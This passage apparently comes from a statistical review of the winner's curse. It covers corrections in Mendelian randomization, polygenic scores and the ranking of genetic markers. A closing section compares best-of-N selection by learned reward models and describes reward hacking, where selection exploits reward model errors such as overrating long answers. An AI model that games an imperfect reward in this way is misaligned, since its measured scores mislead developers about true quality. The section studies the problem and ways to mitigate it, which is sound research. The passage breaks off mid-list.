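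Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2018) call it a common misconception that using only genome-wide significant markers avoids the winner's curse (*Powerful genome-wide design and robust statistical inference in two-sample summary-data Mendelian randomization*). When Jiang and colleagues applied a stricter threshold, p below 5 × 10⁻¹¹, the biases became much smaller, though fewer markers remained. When they removed the markers that had passed in all 100 splits, the biases became two to three times larger.

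### Correcting each effect

Jiang and colleagues also tried the false-discovery-rate correction. When the exposure effects were inflated, it raised the median causal estimate only from 0.0720 to 0.0733, which closed 12% of the gap to the estimate from separate samples. They concluded that such corrections may be more useful for choosing markers than for adjusting their effects.

That may be too pessimistic. The method can cut a borderline z-score by about a third in a scan of a million markers, but here the average change was under 2%. They may have applied it to the few dozen selected markers instead of the whole scan, so it accounted for far too few tests.

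In principle, shrinkage can remove both biases by replacing each estimate γ̂ with γ̃, the average true effect of markers with that estimate, calculated from the correct prior. Among selected markers, the average of γ × γ̃ equals the average of γ̃², so the numerator and denominator of IVW match. This requires separate outcome data and an accurate prior for large effects, which is the part of the prior that a scan estimates least accurately.

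Some researchers have little choice but to correct the inflated effects. *An augmented Mendelian randomization approach provides causality of brain imaging features* uses a correction from polygenic scoring because few independent scans have measured the same brain features.

### A separate sample for selection

The usual design solution is to select markers in one sample, estimate their effects on the exposure in a second, and estimate their effects on the outcome in a third. Zhao and colleagues selected BMI markers in a scan of 173,430 Japanese people, measured the BMI effects in UK Biobank, and took the heart disease effects from a consortium of about 185,000 people. They advise using the best data to estimate the exposure effects, since a poor sample does less harm when it is used only to select markers.

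Because selection no longer biased the effects, the study dropped the significance threshold and used 1,119 independent markers instead of the 44 that were significant. To handle the weak markers, it used shrinkage to set each marker's weight, while a separate formula kept the estimate centred on the true value. A poor choice of prior for the shrinkage therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The estimated odds ratio for heart disease was 1.47 per standard deviation of BMI, with an interval about 40% shorter than with the 44 markers.

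One check of the method was to estimate the "effect" of coronary disease on itself, which should be 1. With 1,650 markers, the estimate was 1.10, with a standard error of 0.11. But weak markers may be more prone to pleiotropy. For HDL cholesterol, the weak markers suggested a protective effect on heart disease, while the significant ones gave much less support for it in several analyses.

Three large samples from similar populations are hard to find, so the two methods below create the independence artificially.

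### Randomizing the selection

Ma, Wang and Wu (2023), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse in Mendelian Randomization*, add random noise to each marker's z-score before selecting markers. They keep a marker with score z when z + w is beyond the cut-off c, where w is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance η². As in the projack, a second score, z − w/η², is independent of the selection. With their default of η = 0.5, the formulas are the same as the projack's for K = 5.

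They then remove most of the added noise with the Rao–Blackwell theorem, as Bowden and Dudbridge did for replications. Given z, they average over all the values of w that would have let the marker pass. For positive scores the result is

corrected z = z − (1/η) × φ(A) / (1 − Φ(A)), where A = (c − z)/η

With the default cut-off of 4.06, the correction leaves a score of 6 at 6.0 but reduces 4.5 to 3.8 and 4.06 to 2.5. It reduces a score of 3.5 that passed through lucky noise to 0.3. The correction is exactly unbiased, which is possible because scores below the cut-off sometimes pass. No formula can achieve this with a fixed cut-off.

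Finally, they subtract the estimated variance of each corrected effect from the squared effect in the IVW denominator, which removes the weak instrument bias. In simulations with a true causal effect of 0.2 and moderate heritability, ordinary IVW averaged 0.182, and its 95% intervals contained the truth only 57% of the time. The new estimator averaged 0.200 with 94% coverage. Its intervals were about as narrow as those from designs with a third sample.

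Ma and colleagues also estimated the effect of BMI on itself, where the true value is 1, using UK Biobank and another large scan. With UK Biobank as the exposure, IVW gave 0.79 and their method gave 1.03. With the scans swapped, which left fewer and weaker markers, their method gave 1.19, with an interval of 1.08 to 1.31 that excluded the true value. For BMI and hospitalization with COVID-19, their method raised the estimated odds ratio from 1.25 to 1.60.

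### Simulated sample splitting

Ma and colleagues' method requires exposure and outcome scans that share no participants. Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2026) proposed MR-SimSS, which allows overlap, in *Simulated sample splitting approach to address biases due to instrument selection*. MR-SimSS uses only published effects and standard errors to imitate splitting the participants into groups.

For an equal split, the program draws the first half's estimate, X₁, from a normal distribution centred on the full estimate X, with the same variance as X. The two halves' estimates must average to X, so the second half's estimate is 2X − X₁. The program selects markers with the first half and estimates their effects with the second.

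For example, if a marker has a z-score of 6 and the draw adds 0.8, the effect estimates in the two halves are 6.8 and 5.2 full-sample standard errors. A half sample has a standard error √2 times larger, so the z-score in the first half is 4.8 and the marker fails the genome-wide threshold. It passes in only about 4% of draws.

When the scans share participants, a three-way version splits the second half again so the exposure and outcome effects come from different simulated people. The program draws the two traits' errors with the correlation that the overlap creates. It repeats the process 1,000 times and averages the causal estimates.

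Forde and colleagues tested MR-SimSS by estimating the effect of BMI on itself in 20 analyses of UK Biobank halves. MR-RAPS is an existing method that allows for weak markers.

| Method | Average estimate (truth = 1) | Root mean squared error | Intervals containing 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVW | 0.84 | 0.164 | 0% |
| MR-RAPS | 0.86 | 0.137 | 0% |
| MR-SimSS (three-way) with IVW | 0.94 | 0.063 | 0% |
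| MR-SimSS (three-way) with MR-RAPS | 0.99 | 0.019 | 85% |
| Debiased IVW, all markers | 1.00 | 0.015 | 25% |

Splitting removes the winner's curse but weakens each marker, so MR-SimSS works well only with a method that allows for weak markers. Debiased IVW avoids selection by using all 1.6 million markers, and it subtracts the expected squared error from the denominator. It had the smallest error, but its intervals were far too narrow. In Ma and colleagues' simulations with low heritability, its estimates were over five times as variable as those from their own method.

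In simulations where the two scans used the same people, the three-way version with MR-RAPS was nearly unbiased and its intervals contained the true value 94% of the time, compared with 48% for IVW. But it needs many markers. With 50,000 people, some settings left about three markers per round, and the error over all settings was more than ten times that of IVW. Loosening the threshold to 5 × 10⁻⁴ cut the error from 0.92 to 0.03.

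Neither method fully removes ranking bias within a region. Researchers usually keep the marker with the smallest p-value from each group of correlated markers, which selects on the same data again. When Forde and colleagues did this, even MR-SimSS with MR-RAPS gave estimates biased towards zero. They recommend choosing among correlated markers without looking at the results. Ma and colleagues keep the marker with the smallest standard error.

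### Polygenic scores

A polygenic score predicts a person's trait or disease risk by adding up many marker effects. The simplest version is

score = Σ (estimated effect × number of copies), over markers with p below a chosen cut-off

The cut-off is usually much looser than the genome-wide threshold, because many weaker markers together improve prediction.

Inflation hurts a risk score's predictions because it is uneven. Estimates for markers with little or no effect are inflated most, so those markers get too much weight relative to strong ones. If every effect were 30% too large, the score would rank people in the same order and correlate with the trait just as well.

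Suppose a scan has 100 independent markers with μ = 5 and 50,000 with no effect, and the cut-off is p < 0.002 (an absolute z-score above 3.09). About 97 real markers and 100 false ones pass. A risk score weighted by the naive estimates captures about 65% of the genetic variance. Shrinking every z-score toward zero by 3.09 raises this to 77%, because the false markers' weights fall almost to zero while the real ones keep a weight of about 2.

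Shi, Park and colleagues (2016), in *Winner's Curse Correction and Variable Thresholding Improve Performance of Polygenic Risk Modeling*, tested this subtraction, which comes from a regression method called the lasso. They also tested the maximum of the conditional likelihood. For type 2 diabetes, the uncorrected score explained 2.29% of the variation in disease status, the conditional likelihood version 2.67%, and the lasso version 3.10%. For schizophrenia, the lasso correction raised the variation explained from 14.0% to 14.9%.

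The lasso correction estimates any single strong effect poorly because it subtracts as much from a z-score of 15 as from one of 4. It can still improve the risk score because prediction depends on the relative weights of all the markers. According to the paper's results section, neither correction helped with colorectal or prostate cancer, although the abstract reports an improvement for all 14 diseases.

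Later scoring methods mostly build shrinkage into the score instead of correcting selected effects. LDpred, available by 2016, combines a prior for the true effects with the linkage disequilibrium (LD) between markers. This divides a single signal among correlated markers and shrinks weak effects towards zero. In Shi and colleagues' comparison on a smaller diabetes scan, LDpred raised the variation explained from 2.47% to 2.73%. Widely used successors such as LDpred2 and PRS-CS work on the same principle. They need no significance cut-off, so they have no separate step for the winner's curse.

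A score that ranks people well can still exaggerate the differences in risk between them. Shi and colleagues found that correcting the effect sizes reduced this exaggeration but sometimes left a substantial bias. Researchers can fix the overall scale by regressing disease status on the score in a fairly small new sample, but this multiplies every weight by the same number, so it can't correct their relative sizes.

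## Whether a correction changes which results rank first

Researchers planning a laboratory study of one marker must choose the marker and want to know how large its effect probably is. Winner's curse corrections adjust the estimated effect size. Whether they also change the choice of marker depends on how much the noise varies between markers.

### When every estimate is equally noisy

Suppose every estimate has the same standard error s. Differentiating Tweedie's formula shows how fast the shrunken effect E(β | y) changes as the estimate y rises:

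d/dy E(β | y) = Var(β | y) / s²

Under Tweedie's formula, the corrected value changes with the estimate at a rate proportional to the posterior variance of the true effect. A variance is never negative, so a larger estimate never gets a smaller corrected value, and the top-ranked marker stays first whatever the distribution of true effects. In practice, the formula can swap neighbouring markers, but only where chance bumps distort the fitted curve. Conditional likelihood also preserves the order, and the false-discovery-rate method produces ties but never reverses the order.

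The original order is also the best one available. Gu and Koenker (2020), in *Invidious Comparisons*, describe Bahadur's 1950 proof that, when populations have equally precise averages, the best rule that treats them all alike is to choose only the one with the highest observed average. Testing first whether the populations differ, and spreading the choice over several if the test finds no difference, gives a worse result on average.

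Even the best rule can pick the wrong marker. In the earlier example of 1,000 markers whose true effects vary as much as the noise, shrinkage correctly lowers the top marker's average estimate from 4.6 to 2.3 standard errors. But the largest true effect among the 1,000 averages 3.2 standard errors, and shrinkage does not close that gap. Gu and Koenker considered choosing the top tenth of a group under the same conditions and found that even a rule based on the exact distribution of true effects is right only about half the time.

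The correction can still affect what researchers do with the top-ranked result. If a laboratory study is worthwhile only for a true effect above 3 standard errors, the naive estimate of 4.6 would justify it and the corrected estimate would not.

### When some estimates are noisier than others

In a GWAS, standard errors differ mainly because some variants are rarer than others. The table shows three invented markers from a scan in which true effects are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.15. Shrinkage multiplies each estimate by 0.15² / (0.15² + standard error²).

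| Marker | Estimate | Standard error | z-score | Share kept | Shrunken effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 36% | 0.18 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8.0 | 90% | 0.36 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.01 | 12.0 | 99.6% | 0.12 |

A has a larger estimate than B, but its shrunken effect is half of B's. The probability that A's true effect exceeds B's is about 8%. C has the smallest effect of the three but also the smallest p-value, because its estimate is so precise. The order is A, B, C by estimated effect; C, B, A by p-value; and B, A, C by shrunken effect.

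Geneticists generally rank markers by p-value, as Forde and colleagues note. Corrections that depend only on the z-score keep that order, because they treat two markers with the same z-score alike. To rank markers by effect size, researchers need a prior for the effects themselves, as in the table.

Henderson and Newton (2013) show in *Making the cut* that ranking by the raw estimate puts too many noisy results at the top, while ranking by p-value puts too many precise ones there. They also show that ranking by shrunken effect favours precise results if the aim is to list the markers with the largest true effects. Suppose a fourth marker, D, has an estimate of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.01, and a shrunken effect of 0.20, slightly above A's. About 5% of markers have a true effect above 0.25. A has a 28% chance of being one of them, and D has almost no chance. A researcher who wants the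 largest average effect should therefore prefer D, but one looking for markers in the top 5% should prefer A.

Henderson and Newton's alternative, the r-value, ranks each result by its probability of belonging in the top group, considering groups of every size. They illustrate it with basketball free throws. In the 2013–14 season, 13 of 461 players had perfect records, with a median of four attempts. Brian Roberts, who had made all 18 of his attempts by the end of December, ranked second by r-value and twelfth by shrunken average. He finished the season with the best percentage among players who had made enough shots to qualify. This is only one player, but the example shows how shrinkage can lower the rank of a good result that rests on few observations.

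Crouch, Inshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Effect Size Ranking to Prioritise Genetic Risk Variants in Common Diseases*, applied a similar idea to a type 1 diabetes scan with 15,573 cases and 158,408 controls. For each marker, they estimated the share of real associations that have larger effects, allowing for the chance that the marker is a false positive. A marker near the gene *ID4*, with an odds ratio of 1.29, missed the genome-wide threshold with a p-value of 10⁻⁶. It still ranked above a marker near *LHFPL5* that passed the threshold with an odds ratio of 1.09. The *ID4* variant has a frequency of 2%, compared with 30% for the *LHFPL5* variant, so its estimate is much noisier.

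Crouch and colleagues gave priority to 26 of 201 independent signals, using a cut-off they chose by eye. These 26 were near genes in the IL-2 immune pathway, which has a known role in the disease, more often than the low-priority signals were. That supports the ranking, but the check is partly circular because researchers learned about this pathway from variants with large effects. In simulations of 10,000 variables, the method's top 1% included only about a quarter of the variables with the top 1% of true effects, compared with 21% for an earlier Bayesian ranking method.

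### Choosing between neighbouring markers

A correction can change the order of markers with equal noise if the markers were selected differently. Selection differs when researchers find a region through one marker and then sequence nearby variants in the same people to look for the causal one. In *Re-Ranking Sequencing Variants in the Post-GWAS Era for Accurate Causal Variant Identification*, Faye, Machiela and colleagues (2013) call the original marker the tag.

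Let μ be the expected z-score of the causal marker, r its correlation with the tag, and Δ the inflation in the tag's score. The causal marker shares only part of the tag's chance error, so the two scores average

tag: rμ + Δ

causal marker: μ + rΔ

The causal marker's lead is (1 − r)(μ − Δ), which shrinks as the inflation Δ grows. With μ = 4 and r = 0.9, the causal marker would score higher than the tag 81% of the time without selection. If researchers examine the region only when the tag passes the genome-wide threshold, Δ averages 2.2 and that percentage falls to about 66%. Subtracting Δ from the tag's score and rΔ from the causal marker's would raise it to about 82%.

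Faye and colleagues estimate Δ with a bootstrap and subtract the appropriate fraction of it from every marker in the region. They also adjust for genotyping errors, which weaken the score of a poorly measured causal marker. In their simulations, the two adjustments together often doubled the chance that the causal marker ranked first. In a prostate cancer scan, the adjustments changed the top marker in two of three regions.

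### Rare variants pooled by gene

Few people carry any one rare variant, so researchers often test all the rare variants in a gene together. If the test is significant, they usually use the same data to estimate a pooled effect or look for the variants responsible.

*Winner's curse in rare variant analysis* (Soave, Hayalioglu and Sun, 2025) simulated a trait 2,000 times on real DNA from 321 people. These people had 11 rare variants in the gene *SIRT1*, four of which affected the trait. The main test compared people who carried any of the 11 variants with people who carried none, and a result counted as significant at p below 0.05. In a second version, one of the four lowered the trait instead of raising it.

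| | All four raise the trait | One of the four lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| True pooled effect | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Power | 26% | 13% |
| Average estimate when significant | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| After bootstrap correction | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| After conditional likelihood | 0.36 | 0.31 |

The significant estimates are nearly the same in both versions, although the true effect is a third smaller in the second. The bootstrap removed about 70% of the inflation. It made the estimates more variable, but their mean squared error (MSE) still fell by more than half. Conditional likelihood did slightly better here, as it tends to when power is low. When Soave and colleagues gave the variants much larger effects in opposite directions, the bootstrap came closer to the true value of 0.13, with an average of 0.20 against 0.27 for conditional likelihood.

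Pooling also lowers the estimate, and no correction for selection can undo this. The four active variants had an average effect of 0.74, and including seven inactive ones reduced the pooled effect to 0.30. Reversing the effect of one variant reduced it further, because opposite effects cancel.

Soave and colleagues then looked separately at the four active variants in the simulations where the gene had passed the test. They did not correct the estimates for individual variants.

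| True effect | Average estimate, all in the same direction | Average estimate, one reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| 0.93 (−0.93 when reversed) | 1.24 | −0.51 |
| 0.83 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The reversed variant's estimate is too small by 45%, while the other three are too large. The test adds the effects together, so the gene is more likely to pass when chance makes the reversed variant look weak. That variant has the second-largest effect but appears to have the smallest, and shrinking all four estimates towards zero would move its estimate further from the truth. Tests that square each variant's contribution before adding avoid this problem, because a large effect in either direction helps the gene to pass. With such a test, all four estimates were too large in magnitude.

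In an earlier study, *Illustrating, Quantifying, and Correcting for Bias in Post-hoc Analysis* (2017), Grinde, Arbet and colleagues showed that selecting a gene can distort the ranking of its variants. They simulated genes with ten variants each in 1,500 cases and 1,500 controls, and measured each variant's effect as the difference in its frequency between the two groups. A bootstrap correction cut both the average bias and the mean squared error of this difference by nearly half.

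The correction changed the ranking most in a gene with five very rare risk variants, four equally rare neutral variants and one neutral variant that was more common. The top-ranked variant was a real risk variant 13% of the time before correction and 48% of the time afterwards. A random choice would have been right 50% of the time, since five of the ten variants were risk variants, so the correction improved the ranking from much worse than chance to no better than chance.

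The ranking was poor because the frequency differences were noisier for some variants than for others. The more common variant had a frequency of 1%, which gave its frequency difference a standard error of about 0.26 percentage points. The true difference for each risk variant was only about 0.07 points, so chance alone often put the more common variant first. In genes where the original ranking was good, the correction sometimes made it slightly worse.

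### Specificity, length and luck

Sampling noise is only one reason the top-ranked gene may not be the most important. In *Specificity, length and luck drive gene rankings in association studies*, Spence, Mostafavi and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary GWAS with burden tests for 209 traits in UK Biobank. A burden test pools the rare variants that disable a gene and compares carriers with non-carriers. The two methods ranked genes very differently. For height, *NPR2* was the second most significant gene in the burden tests but lay in the 243rd most significant GWAS region. The third most significant GWAS region, around *HHIP*, had almost no burden signal.

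Spence and colleagues define a gene's importance as γ², the squared effect on the trait of disabling it. Its specificity is that importance divided by the gene's total importance for all traits that affect survival and reproduction:

specificity = γ₁² / Σγₜ²

Here γ₁ is the effect on the trait under study, and the sum runs over all the traits, in suitable units.

They argue that p-values in burden tests favour specificity. The expected strength of an association grows with γ₁² × p(1 − p), where p is the combined frequency of the disabling variants. Natural selection keeps those variants rarer in genes that matter for more traits, so p(1 − p) is roughly proportional to L / Σγₜ², where L is the number of places where a mutation could disable the gene. Multiplying the two gives

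strength of association ∝ L × γ₁² / Σγₜ²

A gene's rank depends on its length multiplied by how specific its effects are to the trait being studied. A gene with large effects on many traits has few carriers and a noisy estimate, so it can rank below a less important gene that affects only height.

Gene length matters because longer genes have more places where a disabling mutation can occur, and so have more carriers. In the UK Biobank burden tests, longer genes had clearly smaller standard errors but barely larger effects.

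"Luck" here means genetic drift, the random change in a variant's frequency over generations. It mainly affects a GWAS, because a GWAS tests variants one at a time, while a burden test averages over many variants in a gene. For example, if two variants have the same effect but one has drifted to a frequency of 30% and the other to 3%, the expected strength of association is about seven times as high for the more common one. In simulations, Spence and colleagues found almost no relationship between importance and rank among the variants with large effects.

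Correcting z-scores for the winner's curse doesn't remove any of these influences, and neither does a larger sample if researchers still rank by p-value. A larger sample strengthens the evidence for all the associations in roughly the same proportion, so the ranking settles into the order the formula gives, which differs from the order of importance.

Gene length is the easiest influence on rank to reduce, because it affects the precision of an estimate but hardly changes the effect itself. Ranking genes by shrunken effect removes much of a long gene's advantage over a short one, provided both estimates are reasonably precise. If the short gene has very few carriers, shrinkage moves its estimate almost to zero and the long gene still ranks higher.

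The preference for trait-specific genes is harder to remove. Ordinary shrinkage assumes that genes with noisy estimates have the same distribution of true effects as genes with precise ones. Here the most important genes tend to have the noisiest estimates, so ordinary shrinkage would reduce their estimated effects the most. Spence and colleagues suggest using priors based on what geneticists know about each gene, which could allow for larger effects in genes under strong natural selection. Some researchers would also want to keep this preference, since a drug that targets a trait-specific gene may have fewer side effects.

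A correction for noise can do least about the luck that affects variant frequencies, because those frequencies are real features of the population. A repeat study in the same population would find nearly the same frequencies and produce a similar ranking. Ranking variants by effect size reduces the influence of frequency where the estimates are precise, but it can't recover a variant that drift has made too rare to measure. A variant's effect also depends on how strongly it alters the gene, so a small effect may come from a slight change to an important gene. Spence and colleagues therefore recommend combining the evidence from many variants that act on the same gene. When they did this with GWAS data, the total tracked the strength of natural selection on a gene, which they used as a proxy for its importance, better than the burden tests did.

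## How choosing the best of N answers by a learned reward compares

Developers of language models have a selection problem much like a geneticist's. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers to the same question, a second model called a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. Developers usually train the reward model on pairs of answers for which people have marked the one they prefer. Its scores predict human judgement imperfectly, so it probably scored the top answer too high.

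The parts correspond closely to those of a genome scan:

| Genome scan | Best-of-N selection |
|---|---|
| Marker | Answer |
| Estimated effect | Reward score |
| True effect | True quality |
| Chance error in the sample | Error in the reward score |
| Replication in new subjects | Independent check of the chosen answer |

Best-of-N has no significance threshold, because one answer wins however low the scores are. Any inflation in the winning score is therefore ranking bias.

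### Where the arithmetic is the same

Suppose the true quality of the answers is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward model adds independent normal noise, also with variance 1. The scores then have variance 2, so the highest of 512 scores averages √2 × M₅₁₂, where M_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. Since M₅₁₂ is about 3.04, the winning score averages about 4.3. Half of any score is noise on average, so the winner's true quality averages about 2.15.

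Halving the score therefore gives the right number, as it did for the top marker when true effects varied as much as the noise. But the correction halves every score, so the same answer is still chosen. This makes it less useful than in genetics, where researchers publish the effect size and use it in other calculations. A chatbot user sees the answer but not its score, so the corrected score helps only with decisions that depend on its size, such as whether the best answer is good enough to show.

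In this example, the winner's average true quality always rises with more answers, from 1.1 with 10 answers to 1.8 with 100 and 2.15 with 512. The score exaggerates the improvement twofold. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the same shrinkage formula and points out that under it, true quality must keep rising with the score, so independent normal noise can't make best-of-N selection worse as N grows.

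### Measured quality rises and then falls

In experiments, however, best-of-N does get worse. Gao and colleagues could not afford enough human ratings to measure this precisely, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for pairs of answers. They then selected answers with a small reward model and scored the selected answers with the large one.

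As N increased, the winners' quality by the large model's scores first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula:

gain in true quality = d(α − βd), where d² = log N − (N − 1)/N

Here d measures how far selection moves the answers away from what the language model usually writes. Its square is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The value of d is about 2.3 for N = 512 and 3.2 for N = 60,000. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β), where the second term cancels half of the gain from the first. The researchers chose the formula using values of N up to 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000 and report that it predicted the results accurately.

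The score rises faster than αd, and that gap is the winner's curse of the normal example. They attribute most of the βd² term to answers unlike any that the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score length itself, and the top-scoring answer among thousands is then far too long. The fall was slower with larger reward models, as expected if larger models generalize better.

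A reward model is an imperfect substitute for people, so later results on questions with known answers are a useful check. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to draw up to 512 answers to each question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When they selected answers by reward score alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of harder and mostly non-mathematical problems, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. The peaks are probably a little too high, since each is the best of several measurements, but that can't explain drops of this size.

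These answers are either right or wrong, so their quality isn't normally distributed, but the earlier argument still applies. If right answers scored higher on average and both kinds had normal noise of the same size, a higher score would always mean a better chance of being right, and accuracy would rise with N.

### What kind of error could cause the fall?

A small calculation, which is not from the published papers, shows that occasional large errors are enough, even if they don't depend on quality. In the normal example, suppose a fault in the reward model adds 10 points to one answer in 1,000, regardless of its quality.

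| N | Average winning score | Winner's true quality | True quality without the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 512 | 6.7 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 3,000 | 10.8 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 12.1 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

With 10 answers, the fault almost never matters. With 512, there is a 40% chance that at least one answer has the extra points, and that answer is chosen whether or not it is good. The chosen answer's score rises as the number of answers grows, so someone who saw only the scores would think selection kept improving.

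By N = 10,000, about ten answers have the extra points and compete with one another on quality and ordinary noise, so the winner's quality recovers. This is a problem for a theorem in Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. According to the theorem, true quality under best-of-N and similar methods either moves in one direction or turns once, for any bounded measure of quality. In the example it turns twice, and capping quality at 10 in either direction to make it bounded would make no visible difference. The theorem's conclusion does hold if average quality, as a function of the reward score, has at most one turning point. That may often be true, but someone who sees quality start to fall can't be sure that it will keep falling.

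Independent errors cannot make the winning answer worse, on average, than one picked at random. Raising one answer's quality, with its error and all the other answers unchanged, cannot lower its chance of winning, so better answers win at least as often as worse ones. If best-of-N does worse than a random answer, the errors must therefore favour bad answers. The 1.7% on BigBench-Hard is probably such a case, unless the language model's single answers were right that rarely.

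Geneticists who ranked markers by raw effect size would see a similar fall as they added more rare variants. But they have a standard error for each marker and can allow for it, whereas a reward model normally gives only a score.

### A second opinion

A geneticist who doubts a result measures the effect again in new people. Scoring the winning answer again with the same reward model doesn't provide the same check, because the model will usually repeat its first score, such as the 4.3 in the normal example.

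An independent judge, such as a person or an answer key, does work as a replication. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the reward model's, the judge's average score for the winners will be 2.15. A second reward model works only partly as a replication if its errors are correlated with the first model's. With a correlation of 0.5, its scores for the winners will include half of their average 2.15 points of error and will average 3.2. Reward models trained on similar data could easily have errors this correlated.

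Splitting the data is less reliable here than in a genome scan. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines cases where researchers use one model to choose a decision and another, trained on separate data, to estimate its benefit. The estimate is too high by the second model's average error on the chosen decisions. Using separate data makes the two models' chance errors independent, but doesn't remove errors they share because they have the same wrong form.

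Their simplest example has one number to choose, between 0 and 1. The outcome rises in a straight line to its maximum at 0.99, then drops to zero at 1. A researcher fits a straight line through zero, using unlimited data spread evenly over the range. The line's typical error is only about 6% of the maximum. But the line is highest at 1, so a researcher using it would choose 1, where the predicted outcome is 99.5% of the maximum and the true outcome is zero. Fitting a separate line to each half of the data gives the same line both times, with the same false prediction.

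If the number is the length of an answer, this is how Gao and colleagues explain the fall. The reward model is accurate on nearly all answers, but selection favors the few on which it is badly wrong.

In a more realistic case, Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 locations, set up so that no assignment could raise expected employment. The standard method, which estimates the benefit with the same model that chose the assignment, still gave gains of about 60%. Published studies of real refugees had reported gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation shows that the method could produce such gains even when none exist, though it doesn't show that the published gains were false. After Bastani and colleagues shared the criticism privately, one of the original teams developed estimates based on actual outcomes.

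Bastani and colleagues recommend using actual outcomes wherever possible. In a randomized trial, researchers can average the outcomes of people who received the treatment that the model would have chosen, weighting each by how unlikely that treatment was. This gives an unbiased but often very noisy estimate. For best-of-N, developers can similarly have people rate a sample of the winners, or check them against known answers. A developer who instead reports the winners' average reward score will nearly always report an improvement.

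Developers can also use an independent check to decide how many answers to draw. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, uses answers whose reward scores and true quality are both known to find the N at which true quality peaks. They also apply it to a softer selection rule, which picks each answer with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). With λ = 1, an answer that scores one point higher is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. A small λ makes the choice nearly random, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N.

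Tuning N this way limits the damage from a faulty reward model but doesn't correct any score. It also requires true ratings for answers like those that will be selected, and such answers are rare in an ordinary sample.

### Correcting without a standard error

The other genetic corrections use only the original data, but they require a measure of how noisy those data are. Conditional likelihood also requires a cut-off, so in best-of-N it would apply only if a developer rejected every answer below a certain score. Even then, it would not change which answer is chosen if all the scores were equally noisy.

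Geneticists know the noise in a z-score, but developers using best-of-N have to estimate it, and the result depends heavily on their estimate. In the normal example, the total variance of the scores is 2. A developer who attributes 0.5 of that to noise will shrink the 4.3 to 3.2 instead of 2.15, and one who attributes 1.5 to noise will shrink it to 1.1.

A developer could estimate the error variance by resampling the preference comparisons, rather than people, and retraining the reward model each time. The spread between the resulting scores measures how much they depend on the choice of comparisons. It doesn't measure errors that all the retrained models share. If people tend to prefer long answers even when these are wrong, every resample of their preferences will contain that tendency. If half of the error variance were shared by all the models, the developer would see only the other half,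 and would shrink the 4.3 to 3.2 instead of 2.15.

Experiments with several reward models are consistent with this. Yu and colleagues cite Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), who found that combining reward models reduced the exploitation of their errors but did not eliminate it. Yu and colleagues add that training several reward models is too expensive for many organizations.

A developer could also have people rate a random sample of answers, then measure how true quality changes with the reward score. In the normal example, this would give the correct shrinkage of one half. But only about one answer in 800 scores above 4.3, so a sample of 1,000 rated answers would contain one or two like the winner. Geneticists have the same difficulty when they use Tweedie's formula, because they have little data in the tails.

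Tweedie's formula would do badly on the faulty reward model described above. The answers with extra points have scores centred on 10, where the distribution has a small peak. The slope at the top of that peak is zero, so the formula leaves a score of 10 unchanged and estimates the answer's true quality as 10, although the average true quality of such answers is 0. Because the formula assumes normal noise with variance 1, it treats a cluster of very high scores as a cluster of very good answers.

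Shrinkage inside a model can even create a winner's curse. In an example from Bastani and colleagues, employment depends on a person's skills and not on which of two cities, A or B, they go to. Nearly everyone in the past data went to B, so the data can't show whether skills help everywhere or only in B. Ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks large coefficients, splits the effect equally between these two explanations. The model then recommends sending skilled people to B and the rest to A, and predicts a benefit that doesn't exist. If one more unit of skill truly raises the outcome by b, the false benefit averages about 0.2b per person. Refitting the model on new data of the same kind gives nearly the same result.

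This is consistent with the case for shrinkage in a genome scan, where geneticists estimate the distribution of true effects from about a million scores. The regression, by contrast, shrinks two coefficients towards a compromise that researchers can't check against the data.

### When shrinkage and a penalty disagree

A developer who knows how uncertain each score is can shrink the scores or use a lower confidence bound. Shrinkage estimates the average true quality of answers with that score and that much noise. A lower confidence bound subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the score, which favours answers that are unlikely to be bad.

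The two can rank answers differently. In the table, true quality is again normal with variance 1, and the lower bound is the score minus two standard deviations of its noise.

| Answer | Score | Noise (standard deviation) | Shrunken score | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.20 | 0.4 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.10 | 0.6 |

Shrinkage keeps half of A's score and 92% of B's, which leaves A slightly ahead. The lower bound puts B first.

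If the noise levels are right, A is better than B 55% of the time, and by 0.1 on average. B is safer, because A has a 4.5% chance of being worse than the average answer and B has almost none. A developer who wants the best average quality should choose A, but one worried about harmful answers may reasonably choose B.

The case for B is stronger if the reward model tends to overrate uncertain answers like A. If it overrates them by 0.5 on average, A's shrunken score should be (2.4 − 0.5)/2 = 0.95, which is below B's. Any average overrating above 0.2 makes B the better choice. A penalty for uncertainty is therefore useful when uncertain answers tend to be overrated, even for someone who cares only about the average.

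Yu and colleagues tested a penalty of this kind. They call it caution, and it works in four steps:

1. The language model writes answers to GSM8K training questions.
2. The researchers train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of those answers.
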